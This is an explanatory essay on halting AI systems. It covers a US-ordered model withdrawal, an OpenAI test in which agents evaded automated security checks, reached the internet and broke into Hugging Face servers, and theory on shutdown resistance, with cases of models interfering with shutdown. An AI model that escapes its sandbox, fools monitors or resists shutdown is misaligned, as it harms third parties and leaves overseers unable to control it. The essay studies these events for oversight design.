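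The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted its restrictions on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users still had some minor disruption after the halt ended.

By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model. Anthropic cut off more users than the government's order required because it could not carry out a narrower withdrawal. Preparation could have reduced the loss, as it does when a bank is closed. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify nationality. If the government had shared its evidence and allowed time for a filter, Anthropic might not have needed to withdraw the models. But waiting for the filter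 would have been riskier if the bypass had proved serious.

### OpenAI's decision to let an evaluation continue

Two weeks after the government's order, OpenAI faced a smaller decision: whether to stop a test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws with some of their usual safeguards turned off. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to agents in the test, which were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the test "was not required".

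On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had reached the internet through another route. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after another alert, and linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20.

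The intrusion also forced OpenAI to rebuild parts of its research network and pause some training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports "significant cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published that account on August 26. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later.

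Suppose stopping the test for two days in June would have done 1 unit of harm, and the intrusion and its aftermath did 200. A stop that was certain to prevent such an intrusion would have been worthwhile if the chance of one was above about 0.5 percent. But a stop might not have prevented it. OpenAI stopped the service in July, and the agents found another route within days of its return. If a June stop had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the intrusion, the threshold would have been about 5 percent.

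Hindsight makes it easy to judge the staff too harshly, since security teams receive many alerts and outsiders do not know how many similar ones had turned out to be harmless. Still, the responders had already established that agents were using the service in ways nobody had intended. As a precaution, they could have paused the test to investigate without interrupting any customers.

The people who could stop the test also lacked some of the evidence. Another team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July crash did not understand why those messages mattered. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

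For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means staff need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

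This rule goes further than the usual response Shah and colleagues recommend. It suits internal tests, where a false alarm wastes only some research time and agents can do a lot of damage within hours. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a model with millions of users.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring techniques after studying this incident, so the result may exaggerate how well the monitors would detect other kinds of misbehavior. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and found that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people. Occasional human checks may therefore catch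 behavior that automated monitors miss.

### Who may order a stop

Perez examined how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from different developers independently classified each case, following rules fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases Perez kept for analysis.

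Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the reason depended on the type of harm. With fraud, faked videos and biased risk scores, someone could usually intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means of stopping the system were more often missing. More autonomous systems were stopped more often.

The 80 percent figure does not mean that someone should have stopped all those systems. Some harms were over before anyone noticed them, and stopping a useful system over one minor error could have done more harm than good. A database of harmful incidents contains few cases of an overseer mistakenly stopping a sound system, so it cannot show how often that happens. The two language models may also have made some of the same errors, even though they came from different developers.

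Perez also surveyed 40 laws, policies and other rules on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and requires organizations that use these systems to suspend them in some circumstances. But it does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence would justify it, or what must happen before the system restarts.

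No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The government used export controls against Anthropic, although it never published the order or stated its legal basis. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request. Only voluntary agreements supported that request.

Incident-reporting laws do not fill this gap. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm to have already happened, and that companies have up to 15 days to report some of these incidents. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Next Web notes that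 the EU duties for the most powerful general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

Perez would require companies to keep the ability to stop an AI system at several points and give public authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. More stopping points would help if one failed, but they would also give more people a chance to stop something by mistake. Ordering a data center to shut down could be especially destructive because many unrelated customers may share its computers.

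Clear authority to stop a system may not be enough to make an overseer use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Any passing rider could have pressed the marked stop button, but for more than 20 minutes none did, and he died ten days later.

### The off-switch game

The overseers discussed so far decide whether to stop a system that takes no part in the decision. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game to study when an AI system would choose to let a person stop it.

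Suppose the system is considering an action that has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the overseer and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. It aims to do what is best for the overseer but does not know which outcome would follow. If it acts immediately, the average result is 8 − 4, or 4. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If the overseer always knows whether the action is good, the system does best by proposing it and waiting. The overseer will allow the action when it is good and switch the system off when it is bad, for an average of 8.

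Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if the overseer's error rate, e, is below one-third. It is worth 6.8 if the overseer errs 10 percent of the time, but 2 if the overseer errs half the time.

In this example, a needless halt wastes 10 and 80 percent of actions are good, so raising the rate of needless halts by one percentage point does twice as much damage as raising the rate of missed dangers by the same amount. If the overseer never misses a bad action, deferring to it is worthwhile as long as it blocks fewer than half of the good ones. If it never blocks a good action, deferring to it cannot make things worse, however many bad ones it misses.

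A more confident system has less reason to defer. If the action has a 99 percent chance of being good, acting immediately is worth 9.7, and deferring is better only if the overseer errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Few human overseers are that reliable. Gaube and colleagues note that people can miss an AI system's errors, fail to intervene effectively or introduce their own errors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that only a system that remains uncertain about what people want will reliably let them switch it off.

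But a system may be overconfident. Suppose it thinks an action has an 80 percent chance of being good when the true chance is 50 percent, and the overseer errs 40 percent of the time. By the system's own calculation, deferring is worth 3.2 and acting is worth 4, so it acts. At the true odds, acting is worth −5 on average and deferring −1. Designers who do not fully trust a system's judgment should therefore want it to defer even when its own calculation favors acting.

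The game also assumes that the system's goal is to do what is best for the overseer. A system with a different goal may gain nothing from the overseer's judgment and will lose something if the overseer switches it off.

### Agents that care about the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined such agents in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025). According to Perez, its three theorems show that agents whose choices meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button, even when doing so hinders their other goals. They would usually try to prevent the button from being pressed, but in some cases try to cause it.

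Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 6, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 8 on average. If disabling the button reduces the agent's total value by 1, it gets 9, so it will do that. Suppose its designers try to fix this by raising the value of being shut down to 14. Leaving the button alone is then worth 12 on average, but the agent can get 13 by making sure that someone presses it, after the same reduction of 1.

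The designers could set both values to exactly 10, so that the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent then finds a slightly better way to do its task, worth 10.5, it again gains by disabling the button, provided that doing so loses less than 0.25 in value. Noticing small differences between options makes an agent useful, but it also makes exact indifference hard to maintain.

Patience can also make an agent more likely to interfere with shutdown. Suppose an agent gains one unit of reward for every day it runs and faces a 50 percent chance of being shut down before a 100-day job begins. If it values all 100 days equally, it would give up as much as 50 units to prevent the shutdown. If it values only the first day, it would give up at most 0.5 units, but it would be useless for long projects.

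A sufficiently valuable task could outweigh any penalty designers set for disobeying a shutdown command. Benavoli and colleagues, whose work Perez describes, prove that no ordinary scale of values can make disobedience always wrong. They would give the stop command absolute priority over every other goal. That works only if the systems around the agent can safely handle a sudden stop, which the train at Lac-Mégantic could not.

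Training can create the same problem by accident. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a reinforcement learning system may learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly, and that only some training methods prevent this. In controlled tests, some advanced AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

These results assume that the agent has stable preferences and understands how its actions affect the button, which may be only partly true of current models, so they do not show that every AI system will resist. But they are a good reason not to rely on a system's cooperation. An overseer can limit a system's permissions before it starts and keep the means of stopping it outside its reach. The overseer can also keep secret some of the signs it looks for, since a system that knows what will trigger a halt may rush to finish first.

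### How far the comparison with banks goes

AI monitors and bank supervisors both look for rare dangers among many sound cases, so both need to know the base rate to interpret a warning. Both also have to consider the people who depend on what they might stop. For a company that has built its customer service around one AI model, suddenly losing the model may be as disruptive as losing access to its bank account.

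Halting an AI system is usually much easier to reverse than closing a bank. A developer can restart a model exactly as it was, and its users have less reason to hurry to leave, because those who leave last do not lose money to those who left first. Temporarily halting a system to investigate is therefore a better option for AI than for most banks.

But a halt that is easy to reverse is also easy to end too soon, as OpenAI's restart on July 7 showed. A halt may also cause losses that can't be reversed, such as a user missing a deadline.

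AI systems also differ from banks in that every copy of a model has the same flaws. Two banks may hold similar loans, but one bank's insolvency does not prove that the other is insolvent too. If one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, the others will probably do the same. An overseer who finds a serious flaw may therefore have to halt millions of sessions, and replacing the model with a closely related one may not help.

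The shared flaw also makes it easier to gather evidence. Suppose a sound model triggers the monitor in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a flawed model triggers it in 11 of every 10,000. At a million sessions a day, the developer can expect about one flag every 14 minutes from the sound model and 11 from the flawed one. If the sessions are independent, 11 flags in that time would multiply the odds of a flaw by more than 10 million. The developer could then be nearly certain that the model was flawed, even though each flag is only weak evidence about the session it came from.

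Halting a system because of flags works only if misbehavior caused them. News of a software bug might lead thousands of people to ask the same unusual but harmless question, which could also cause flags. And a model that misbehaves only when one rare opportunity arises might trigger no alarms until it is too late to stop it.

A bank is also easier to destroy completely than an AI model. Its accounts, licenses and property belong to a legal entity that a court or regulator can control, whereas a model is a file that people can copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, no overseer can recall every copy.

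Even unpublished models can be hard to track down. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material they found in the network, left there by the earlier agents, to regain administrator access. Before letting an AI system resume, an overseer therefore has to look for other copies and remove whatever the system left behind.
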